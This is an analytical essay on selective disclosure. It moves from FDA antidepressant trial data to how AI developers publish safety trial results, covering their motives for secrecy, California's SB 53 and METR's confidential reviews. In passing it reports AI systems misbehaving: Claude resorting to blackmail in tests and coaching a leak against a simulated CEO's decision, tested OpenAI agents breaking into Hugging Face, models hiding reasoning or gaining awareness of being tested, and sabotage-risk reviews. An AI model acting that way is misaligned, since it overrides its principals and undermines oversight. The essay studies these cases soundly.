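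To measure selective disclosure, researchers need a complete list of trials to compare with the published ones. American drug regulation provides such a list. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use as support for a new drug, including the methods for collecting and analysing the data. It must later submit the results of the planned analysis along with the raw data, which the agency's statisticians check.

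*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared those files with the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

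Turner and colleagues found no publication for 31% of the trials. Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive in the journals, but the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The journal articles also made the drugs look more effective. On average, patients on the drugs did better than those on placebo by 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an inflation of 32%. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%.

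Both missing trials and misleading papers raised the apparent effect. In the FDA's figures, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15, so leaving out the unpublished trials raised the overall average from 0.31 to about 0.37. The way the papers presented their results accounts for most of the remaining increase. Eleven papers highlighted a positive result when the main outcome specified in advance had not reached significance, and nine of them didn't report that outcome.

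The median unpublished trial had 146 patients and the median published one had 153, so the unpublished trials didn't go unpublished just because they were small. The drugs did beat placebo in the complete data, but selective disclosure had exaggerated their benefit.

Turner and colleagues counted a trial as unpublished if it had no paper of its own, even if it appeared in a paper covering several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of 74 FDA-registered antidepressant trials, found 32 without their own article, but only nine of these were completely unpublished. The other 23 appeared in papers that combined several trials. This was often not much better for readers, because only 22% of the trials published solely in such papers had individual results for the original question of whether the drug beat placebo. One duloxetine trial appeared in 44 publications,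 which a reader could easily mistake for a lot of separate evidence.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* tracks the negative results among 105 trials, including the 74 from 2008. The FDA had judged 52 of the trials negative or questionable. Of those, 27 were never published. Ten more were published as positive because the papers omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Another five had abstracts that concluded the treatment was effective despite the negative result. Someone reading only the abstracts would therefore recognise ten of the 52 as negative.

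Selective reporting of antidepressant trials is well measured, but it may be more severe than in other fields. *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples of selective reporting in 40 medical conditions and about 50 treatments, so the problem is widespread. But studies of drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety found less of it than Turner and colleagues found for antidepressants, so the 32% is unsuitable as a standard discount for AI safeguards.

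### What registration has and has not repaired

In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that it would require researchers to register a trial in advance if they wanted to publish it. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 US law required public registration of many trials and called for a public database of results.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update under the same title as the 2008 study, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 positive, and journals had published all of them as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven (47%) had a publication that agreed with the FDA, up from 11% for the older drugs. The update's count for the older drugs differs slightly from the 2008 figure of 3 in 36. The inflation of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05, but because the newer drugs also had smaller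 effects, inflation as a share of the true figure fell less, from about a third to about a fifth.

Vilazodone shows that negative trials could still go unpublished. Its developers had run seven trials, of which the two positive ones appeared in journals and the five negative ones did not. With the invented figures used earlier, two successes in two trials would give a 96% chance that a treatment works, but two in seven would give only about 50%. However, three of the five unpublished trials tested only doses well below the 40 mg used in the published ones, so they may show only that low doses don't work. Developers of AI safeguards will often have a similar explanation, that the early failures involved an unfinished version. The explanation may be right, but outsiders can only assess it if they know about the failures.

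The update also found a paper that pooled two negative trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, and reported a significant combined result. The paper handled dropouts differently from the planned main analysis. When Turner and colleagues pooled the planned results, the effect was 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.28. Pooling alone would not have made the result significant, so the change in handling dropouts was decisive.

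Registration probably helped, but the comparison can't prove it, because lawsuits and publicity about antidepressant trials had also put pressure on companies. Four drugs are also a small sample, particularly since a company probably decides once how to publish all its trials of a drug. Five of the six completely unpublished trials involved vilazodone.

Enforcement has been poor. By the time of the update, the US government had failed to collect the more than $5 billion in fines that had accrued under the 2007 law, and many journals that officially required registration were still publishing trials registered late or not at all. A rule that companies can ignore without penalty may improve the public record but leave it incomplete. The FDA's files are more complete because a company that wants its drug approved has to submit its results to the agency.

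### Thirty-one results for 857 models

AI safety trials have no equivalent of the FDA's files, so researchers can't calculate how much selective disclosure inflates the apparent benefit of safeguards. They can count how often developers disclose anything about safety, as SemiAnalysis did for nine leading Chinese developers in October 2026. Of 857 models, the firm found 31 with safety results of their own and 813 with no safety disclosure of any kind, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

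The count covers tests of models, not trials of safeguards. According to The Indian Express, it included results on harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities. Arab48 reports that 116 of the models were for research rather than products, and that SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions. The percentage is therefore hard to interpret, since a developer that releases a model in ten sizes and thoroughly tests only the largest gets credit for one release in ten, even if almost everyone uses the largest. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, partly because the companies name and count versions differently.

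The larger difficulty is that the count would be the same whether the companies tested all 857 models and published 31 results or tested only 31 and published every result. The lack of a published result is strong evidence that no test took place only if developers who test usually publish. Suppose that developers test half of their models and publish results for 7% of those they test, which would produce roughly the share that SemiAnalysis found. A model with no published results would then have a 48% chance of having been tested, down from 50%. If developers instead published results for 95% of the models they tested, that chance would be 5%.

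There are some signs that private testing happens. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a forum post, mentions an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release without saying so. The claim is unverified and deserves little weight. CAICT, a research institute linked to the Chinese government, provides better evidence that tests can exist without a usable public result. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, rating two as high risk and nine as medium risk. But as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes, most of the institute's reported results are anonymised, so readers usually can't tell which model got which result.

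A developer's silence may mean it got a bad result, since a developer with a good result and nothing to lose by publishing it would presumably publish. But developers may also stay silent for other reasons, such as security or competition, and many may have no result to publish. It is more accurate to describe what is missing from the public record. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, did this when it assessed a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It wrote that the developer "did not self-report results" on tests of agent security, which leaves open whether Z.ai had run any.

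The SemiAnalysis report gave no comparable figures for American companies, so it can't show that Chinese developers disclose less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major releases, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that, outside the strongest performers, the industry was far behind on basic transparency. The American companies might also have a low percentage if their smaller models and updates were counted by the same rules.

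### Attacks that worked and defences that worked

The public record of AI safety is probably biased in two directions. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, point out that successful new attacks make attractive academic papers, while failed attacks and failed replications may go unpublished. Developers can have the opposite incentive. Their reports may emphasise defences they have evaluated and omit attacks they didn't try or results that are awkward to disclose. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that neither kind of publication is an unbiased census.

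This argument is based on incentives, not measurement. Without a list of all the attacks and defences tried, nobody can say how large either bias is, and there's no reason to expect them to cancel. Suppose academics try 20 attacks on a safeguard and publish the two that work, while the developer tries ten others and publishes the eight that the safeguard blocked. Readers then know of ten attacks, of which the safeguard stopped 80%. Across all 30 attacks, it stopped 26, or 87%. With other numbers, the published figure could just as easily be too high.

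Leaving out failures also weakens a claim that a defence is reliable more than a claim that an attack exists. An attack that reliably gets past a safeguard shows that the safeguard can fail, however many other attacks the academics tried and abandoned. The abandoned attempts matter for estimating how hard it is to find such an attack. But a single unreported successful attack would refute a developer's claim that a safeguard withstands attack.

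Ulurmak and Kurban add that some models are easier to attack. Outsiders can modify and inspect an open-weight model in ways they can't with a model they reach only through a company's interface. If open models have more published failures, that may be partly because they are tested more. A closed model with few known failures may be safer, or outsiders may have had fewer ways to look for failures.

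### Whether an honest developer needs to give the count

Readers need to know how many trials a developer ran even if they trust its staff not to lie. A truthful report that a safeguard succeeded in one trial doesn't show how often it succeeds, because the staff may have left out trials in which it failed.

A company's statement that a safeguard worked in a trial is equally true whether there was one trial or five. An honest company won't invent a success, but it may leave failures unmentioned without anyone intending to mislead. For example, five teams at the company might each try a safeguard. Four get disappointing results, assume they set something up wrong and move on to other work. The fifth gets a good result and writes it up, and the company's safety report includes it. Everyone has behaved honestly, and the person who wrote the safety report may never have heard of the other four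 trials.

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. Sparks (2009) recalls Rosenthal's worst case in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, where journals are full of the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in researchers' drawers. Every published study could then be honestly reported and still be wrong. Even with the FDA's files, Turner and colleagues could not determine whether the missing antidepressant trials went unpublished because companies and researchers hadn't submitted them, because journals had rejected them, or both.

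A stronger version of the objection is that a careful developer looks at all its trials before it says anything, so its announcement may summarize the evidence rather than report one lucky result. Suppose the developer runs five trials and announces that the safeguard works if at least two succeed, and otherwise says nothing. A working safeguard meets this threshold 81% of the time and a useless one about 2% of the time, so the announcement raises the chance that the safeguard works from 20% to 90%. This is much stronger evidence than a single fully disclosed success.

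But outsiders can only give the announcement that much weight if they know the developer's rule for deciding which trials to announce. The developer can tell them in a sentence, for example by saying that it ran five trials of the safeguard and two succeeded. This doesn't reveal how the safeguard works or how to get around it. Outsiders who trust the developer can believe the count without seeing the trials, but they still need to be told it.

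Even an honest developer may not know how many trials it ran, because someone has to decide whether a run that crashed halfway counts as a trial and whether last month's version was the same safeguard. People tend to be stricter with results they dislike. Anthropic, for example, followed up only the less reassuring answers in its survey about Claude Opus 4.6. Logging each trial before its result is known would help, and registering the plan would also fix in advance which outcome is measured and how it is analyzed. Outside assessments need a similar record of which companies took part. If companies can withdraw silently, as they could in one METR assessment, the published results cover only those that stayed.

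If a developer can't say how many trials it ran, outsiders can still work with a range. Under the assumptions of the first example, if a success came from between one and ten trials, the chance that the safeguard works is between 71% (one trial) and 38% (ten trials). The missing count matters only if a decision would change within that range, in which case the developer should find out how many trials it ran before anyone relies on the successful one.

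## Why developers keep early trials private

A developer may keep a trial private because the safeguard failed, because it worked so well that the company wants to keep it from competitors, or because nobody had time to write it up. Developers who stay quiet out of embarrassment are mostly withholding failures, so the safeguards that outsiders hear about look better than they should. Outsiders may also underestimate what is possible, because companies guarding commercial secrets mostly withhold successes.

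The fullest discussion of these motives is a 2025 essay, *On closed-door AI safety research*. Its author is confident that leading AI companies keep some safety research internal, but much less sure why. The evidence for the possible reasons is uneven:

| Reason | Results it tends to hide | Evidence that it affects AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing up | Any, especially minor ones | Fairly good: even staff who feel free to publish mention it |
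| High bar for publication | Small or inconclusive ones | Some testimony |
| Commercial advantage | Successes | Press reports about one company, and interviews in another industry |
| Embarrassment | Failures | Testimony that conflicts |
| Criticism for not using a costly measure | Successes | None beyond the argument itself |
| Legal exposure | Failures, and successes the company didn't use | An argument from incentives, and a disputed case in another industry |
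| Misuse | Details of failures | A sound argument, but hard to check in any one case |
| Contamination of training data | Test scenarios and alarming behaviour | Weak, except for test scenarios |
| Fear of misreading | Alarming early results | One public episode |

### What staff say

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people at the company worked on safety, mostly on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). He added that "most of the work which is done isn't published". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company did publish most of its research relevant to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Both may be right, because they were describing different work. A small trial of a filter is practical work, so French-Owen's remark is more relevant here.

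Staff also disagree about how much pressure there is. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said he had met pushback on a few projects when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao didn't feel such pressure himself but conceded that an average colleague might. Another former OpenAI employee told the essay's author that the Superalignment team, since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. An Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. More recently, another described researchers there as "generally very free to publish things".

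These accounts show that companies hold back some safety research and that experiences differ within a single company, but not how often companies do so. They come from a handful of people whom the author could reach or who had already commented in public. Several are anonymous, and their remarks concern research in general rather than small trials of safeguards.

### Too much work for too small a result

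A team might finish an 80-run trial in a day and then need weeks to write a paper about it. The second Anthropic researcher said teams often "do some calculus" to weigh the research's usefulness against the effort of publishing it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) also lists the wish to avoid writing a paper among the mundane reasons for not publishing. The essay's author thinks the time needed to write papers and merely incremental results probably explain most unpublished safety work.

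Lack of time may well be the reason, although it is also the most comfortable one for an employee to give. It explains why developers don't write full papers about these trials, but not why they don't publish even a paragraph. A developer who has counted 3 harmful runs in 40 with a safeguard and 8 in 40 without it could publish those figures in an afternoon. The essay suggests publishing such results as short research notes on company blogs.

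A company that is proud of its research may also refuse to publish minor work. Small trials are the most likely to be rejected, since many of them test a known technique on a new model and are inconclusive. This standard probably excludes more failures than successes, even if it is meant to apply equally to both, because a safeguard that made no difference in 80 runs rarely looks like a discovery.

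A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that getting approval to publish had come to require more steps, and researchers at Google DeepMind reportedly need to convince several colleagues. It is unclear from either account whether the reviewers object to weak work or to unwelcome conclusions. Companies can also relax their standards for publishing when they want to. OpenAI published its experiment with documents about well-behaved AI systems even though the benefit mostly vanished in realistic conversations, and it called the results preliminary.

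### Keeping an advantage over competitors

Some safety measures make a product better. If a developer stops a coding agent from cheating on its tests, customers get code that works, and a rival who reads about the method can offer the same. A company might also withhold a method in the hope of a head start when regulation tightens, though none of the staff quoted in the essay says this has happened.

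The best evidence of commercial secrecy concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had made it harder to publish, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that the new rules included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The aim was to stop competitors from benefiting. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

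The report of DeepMind's embargoes is credible because it has seven sources, but it covers research papers in general and doesn't show that DeepMind embargoed a trial of a safeguard. Although an embargo only delays a paper, the delay can matter a lot for a small trial because the company may have replaced the tested model by the time outsiders read about it.

A reader of the essay objected that customers have little reason to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe. A global disaster would harm everyone, not just the customers of the company that caused it, so a company gains little by being the only one with a safeguard against it. On this view, companies have a commercial reason to hide only their safeguards against everyday failures. The author replied that everyday failures and catastrophic risks overlap. A model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks wastes a customer's money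 and is also a warning of something worse. The reader largely agreed. If French-Owen is right about what OpenAI's safety staff mostly work on, many internal trials also concern everyday failures, so companies would still have a commercial reason to keep those trials private.

Makers of self-driving cars face a similar choice. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in 2023 about records of crashes and near-crashes. All saw benefits in sharing, and one complained that autonomous cars repeatedly collect the same data around the San Francisco Bay Area. But most were unwilling to make such records public, because the records reveal how a company defines danger and builds its models, where its cars fail and who might be liable. One interviewee added that much of the data came from prototypes that had never reached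 production, which is also true of many AI trials. The interviewees considered privacy and technical obstacles manageable, and Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies may use these obstacles as excuses.

Sandhaus and colleagues found their interviewees through their own professional networks, and most were engineers and researchers rather than the executives who decide what to release. A crash record also reveals more than the result of a safeguard trial. It can contain camera images, sensor readings and the car's decisions, from which a competitor can learn a great deal, whereas a competitor learns almost nothing from the statement that a safeguard failed in 3 of 40 runs. The test scenarios are more sensitive than such a result. Many of the interviewees said that working out which situations are dangerous can take longer than finding a solution, and an AI company's scenarios list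 the dangerous situations it has identified.

### A problem without a solution, and a solution nobody uses

When a safeguard fails its trial, the developer has a problem to report and nothing reassuring to say about it. The former OpenAI policy researcher said it was "much harder" to publish policy work that presents a problem without a solution. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the lab had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A wish to avoid a public quarrel might explain why the lab held back the work on OpenAI's models, but embarrassment can't.

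Companies have published awkward findings alongside impressive successes. OpenAI reported that its anti-scheming training had made models more aware of being tested, and Anthropic reported that a method found by its automated researchers had gained only half a point in production. These cases don't show whether companies would publish a trial that produced only bad news.

A developer may also have reason to keep a successful trial private. For example, a second model that checks every answer might halve the rate of harmful behaviour but double the cost of running the product. If the developer publishes this result but doesn't use the checker, critics can blame it for every harm the checker would have prevented. Keeping the trial private avoids this criticism because outsiders don't know the developer had that option.

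The essay offers this only as a theory, without testimony. A developer could answer much of the criticism by publishing the cost along with the benefit, and another team might then find a cheaper version. Still, the fear has some basis. The essay's example is the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank was likely to leak and catch fire in collisions. By the essay's account, Ford knew of fixes as cheap as a one-dollar plastic baffle and built the car without them. Ford's decision looked much worse because the company knew of an affordable fix.

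### Results that may end up in court

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that secrecy about deployed AI systems is an economically rational response to competition and the risk of lawsuits. A company's logs can contain evidence of bias, leaked private data or manipulation. The same reasoning applies to a trial. If a safeguard failed in 8 of 40 runs and the company released it anyway, the record of the trial shows that the company knew about the failures. But Strauss and colleagues infer the motive from companies' incentives and don't document a case in which a company's lawyers stopped it from publishing a safety result.

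An example from another industry comes from a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta, the owner of Facebook, and other social media companies over harm to young people. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) describes a November 2025 filing about Project Mercury, an internal study that Meta's scientists conducted with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then stopped further work, published nothing, and told Congress that it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One employee allegedly compared this to tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad" and keeping it to themselves, as Morris reports in *Allegations against Meta*.

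Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, argued that the people who felt better after quitting were those who already believed Facebook was bad for them, so the result was not evidence about the effect of using it. This is a real weakness, because people in such a study know whether they have stopped using Facebook, their expectations can influence their answers, and it is hard to think of a convincing placebo. But Meta could have published the result with that caveat, or designed a better study. Stone also said that other, public studies had found the same effect, which makes it harder to see how publishing this one would have hurt Meta.

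The available evidence doesn't settle whether Meta would have found the same fault in the method if people had felt worse without Facebook. The internal documents were not public when the filing became news. Meta had asked the court to strike them, and it accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively.

An AI developer could conclude from the case that it may be safer to publish, because a private result can still come out in a lawsuit, where it will look like a cover-up. Or the developer could decide not to run studies that might produce unwelcome results, which would be worse for safety than secrecy. To reduce this danger, Strauss and colleagues want legal protection for companies that share data. They point out that US banks must report suspicious transactions and that the law shields them from civil liability when they do so in good faith.

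### Keeping details from attackers and from future models

A list of the phrasings that got past a filter shows attackers how to get past it, at least until the developer fixes it. Delaney and colleagues accept this as a reason to withhold some research on resistance to attacks, and the essay doesn't count secrecy about such details as hoarding. But the argument applies much less to the result, because an attacker gains very little from reading that a filter stopped 37 of 40 attacks. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is sincere when it cites misuse, because they would need to see the material it is withholding.

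Developers may also want to keep some information from future models, which learn from text on the internet. If a company publishes its test scenarios, a later model may recognise them, which is a good reason to keep the scenarios private. A more speculative worry is that models which read about misbehaving AI systems will misbehave too. The researcher Alex Turner calls this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

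In OpenAI's experiment, the version of the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems did about as well in realistic conversations as the version trained on good examples, so one more report about a small trial is unlikely to do any harm. Turner himself doubts that self-censorship would make a difference among the trillions of other words and word fragments in the training data, and discusses filtering that data instead.

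### Fear of being misread

If a developer publishes a trial with 8 harmful runs in 40, others may report that its model is dangerous 20% of the time. The essay accepts that a team may briefly hold back an alarming result while it investigates, partly because false alarms could lead people to ignore later warnings, but this doesn't justify withholding the result permanently.

Anthropic's experience in May 2025 is the usual example of what can go wrong. Its safety report on the Claude 4 models described tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail and others in which it contacted the authorities about a user's wrongdoing. In a comment on the essay, one reader recalled "a lot of news articles vilifying Claude" and thought Anthropic was being punished for its openness. Another thought the criticism was fair because Anthropic had presented the behaviour as a desirable feature. A reply showed that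 this reader had misread the report, quoting its warning that Claude's initiative in such tests could reach "more concerning extremes".

The reaction didn't stop Anthropic from publishing results of this kind. In July 2026 it released a study in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked inside a simulated version of the company. Claude found conflicting safety results for a new model, and a fictional chief executive told it he had decided to release the model. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026), Claude then tried to alert outside researchers, and when that failed, it coached a junior employee on how to leak the evidence.

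Other companies may have concluded from the coverage in 2025 that openness does them no good, but they would have had no reason to announce it. A few forum comments are weak evidence that such coverage deters developers from publishing. One commenter suggested that Anthropic could have avoided the problem by testing language models in general rather than mainly Claude. That might work for a study of common failures, but a developer that tests a safeguard on its own unreleased model would take all the blame itself.

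### What counts of published papers leave out

Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Strauss and colleagues used a broader definition and counted 383 papers on safety and reliability from those three companies plus Meta and Microsoft between January 2020 and March 2025. They also report some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind.

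That fall concerns AI research in general, not only safety, and it has at least two possible causes, both mentioned by Strauss and colleagues. DeepMind may have held papers back, or its staff may have done less publishable research as the lab turned to building Gemini, Google's main AI model. A count of papers can't distinguish between these causes because it leaves out unpublished studies.

Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the three companies on controlling AI systems that a developer doesn't trust, but the companies may have tested such controls privately. They say that leaving out unpublished research is potentially a significant limitation of their method. Even the published papers are hard to count. An error in their code made them miss some relevant papers at first, and they issued a correction.

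Counts of published research are especially likely to miss early trials. Strauss and colleagues leave out system cards, the safety reports that companies issue with new models, although a small trial is more likely to be mentioned in a system card than to have its own paper. Among the 9,439 papers they collected, they found only four about moderation and filtering practices. Companies that run chatbots presumably do far more tests of their filters than that.

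### Reasons to publish

Delaney and colleagues argue that a reputation for safety probably helps a company attract customers and talented staff. Publishing may also help with recruitment, since many researchers want credit for their work. Nolan reports figures from the research firm Zeki Data on research and advanced-engineering hires by ten AI companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. DeepMind's share of these hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% by 2025–26. Zeki suggests that the new publication rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

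The timing fits, but much else changed in the same period. Current and former employees told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Secrecy plausibly drives away some recruits, but these figures can't show how many.

Alarming findings may also be good for business. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that Anthropic "seems to have an incentive to say LLMs [large language models] are very dangerous". He argued that the company often emphasises AI's dangers while presenting itself as the one best placed to reduce them. Anthropic had not responded to the Bureau's request for comment when the article appeared.

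If Shenk is right, this incentive counters the embarrassment of publishing some results but not others. A demonstration that models can do frightening things supports both parts of the message, while a trial in which Anthropic's own safeguard failed would undermine the second. So a company with this motive might be very open about dangers but say little about failed remedies.

Shenk interprets Anthropic's motives but offers no evidence of them, and the July study doesn't fully fit his interpretation. The Bureau found that Anthropic's 14,000-word post never mentioned that the executive Claude defied was a simulated version of Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. His name appeared only in the transcripts. A company that wanted to cause as much alarm as possible would have led with that detail.

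### What the law requires

Voluntary promises have not reliably overcome these motives. Leading AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would publish reports on significant new models. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*.

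In September 2025 California passed SB 53, a law on *frontier models*, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. New York and the European Union have their own rules, which may differ in reach. Under SB 53, a developer must post a report on its website before it makes a new frontier model available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). A substantially modified version of an existing model also needs a report. Much of the required content is basic, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and whether outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a yearly framework describing how they identify and reduce such risks, including risks from using models internally,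 according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every quarter. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) adds that an incident report must state whether internal use of a model was involved, so an incident before release can count. The law exempts both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from public records requests (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025).

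None of these duties applies to a trial just because it tests a safeguard. A developer that tests whether a safeguard stops a coding agent from deleting customers' files can probably leave the trial out of every risk summary, because the harm is serious but hardly catastrophic. A large developer that tests a filter against requests for help with biological weapons may use the result in its assessment of catastrophic risk, and must then publish a summary of that assessment before it releases the model. But the summary needn't list the individual trials or the versions of the filter that failed. If the company never releases the model, it doesn't have to post a report on it.

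Developers may redact the published documents only as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. According to Kilpatrick Townsend, they must also describe the character of a redaction and justify it. Readers can therefore see that something was removed, but they can't tell if a developer left a trial out of the document from the start.

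SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that announces one successful trial and omits four failures has said nothing false, but a court would have to decide whether the omission made the announcement misleading.

Companies can also share results with one another without publishing them. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in dangerous capabilities. The full agreement isn't public, but based on the available information, it doesn't appear to cover measures for dealing with those capabilities. If it doesn't, a company could honour it without telling anyone whether its safeguards had worked.

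## What confidential review can and cannot establish

A developer that won't publish a trial can still show it to an outside reviewer who promises to keep the details secret. The public may then read that the reviewer saw the evidence and agrees with the company. The strength of this endorsement as evidence depends on how likely the reviewer would have been to agree if the company had been wrong.

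Suppose a reader thinks a company's claim about a safeguard has a 50% chance of being right. A reviewer who studies all the transcripts might agree with 90% of right claims and 30% of wrong ones. Her agreement would raise the chance that the claim is right to 75%. A reviewer who sees only the company's summary might agree with 95% of right claims and 80% of wrong ones, so his agreement would raise the chance to 54%.

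Readers rarely know these rates, but they can ask what the reviewer saw, who chose it, whether the reviewer could rerun anything, and whether the reviewer could have published a negative verdict. METR has disclosed more about its terms than most reviewers have. Its documents range from the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies. They assess model risks rather than safeguard trials, but the same questions apply to both.

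| Review | What METR saw | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, an internal review, sample test data, answers to its questions | The risk is low, but three parts of the argument have significant problems |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | The risk is very low but not negligible, and several supporting claims are weak |
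| May 2026: automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | The report and some non-public materials | The risk is very low, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish this |
| Frontier Risk Report: AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company's most capable internal models and a range of non-public information | Agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but not highly robust ones |

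### What the reviewer saw

In October 2025, METR had both the redacted and the unredacted report, so it could tell readers what kind of material Anthropic had removed, such as details of how it trains models. METR judged the redactions justified and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. It also found that the only redactions that mattered to its verdict were an estimate of the computing power behind Opus 4 and some differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Someone with only the public version couldn't have known which redactions mattered.

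METR's questions also led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant and nine minor problems, some of them new, so its readers see only part of what the review found.

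A report with no redactions can still leave out a lot. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal evidence that the public couldn't see, including the survey of 16 employees, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

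Reviewers can also receive more than they can read. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. A reviewer could read all the material from a trial with 80 short runs.

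### Who chose the evidence

Selective disclosure can mislead a reviewer as well as the public. If a company shows her only the trials that went well, she can check every transcript and honestly agree with the company.

METR tried to reduce this danger in October 2025 with an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions that it asked Anthropic to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic knew of no other information essential to assessing the model's dangerous capabilities. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. The reviewer of a small trial could likewise ask the company to state in writing how many times it had tested the safeguard, and to let its staff see the answer.

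METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed one person, whose account didn't differ substantially from the company's. The method is good, but one interview is a weak check. If one employee in five knew about an undisclosed problem, there would be an 80% chance that a randomly chosen interviewee didn't know about it.

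### Whether the reviewer could rerun anything

METR couldn't directly verify the estimates of computing power in the October 2025 report, even though they mattered to its verdict. Its agreement on that point shows only that it found Anthropic's figures believable. For the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR ran its own evaluations on the companies' internal models and could read the models' full chains of thought.

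In both reviews of Opus 4.6, METR based its agreement partly on what had happened since the model's release. In March 2026, METR wrote it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In May, METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. METR's agreement could therefore mean that it found the evidence convincing, or only that it thought the conclusion was probably right.

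A new safeguard has no public record, so its reviewer has to rely much more on the trial itself. She can rerun the analysis, collect new runs and try some scenarios of her own. For a filter tested on a few dozen short tasks, this might take a day or two.

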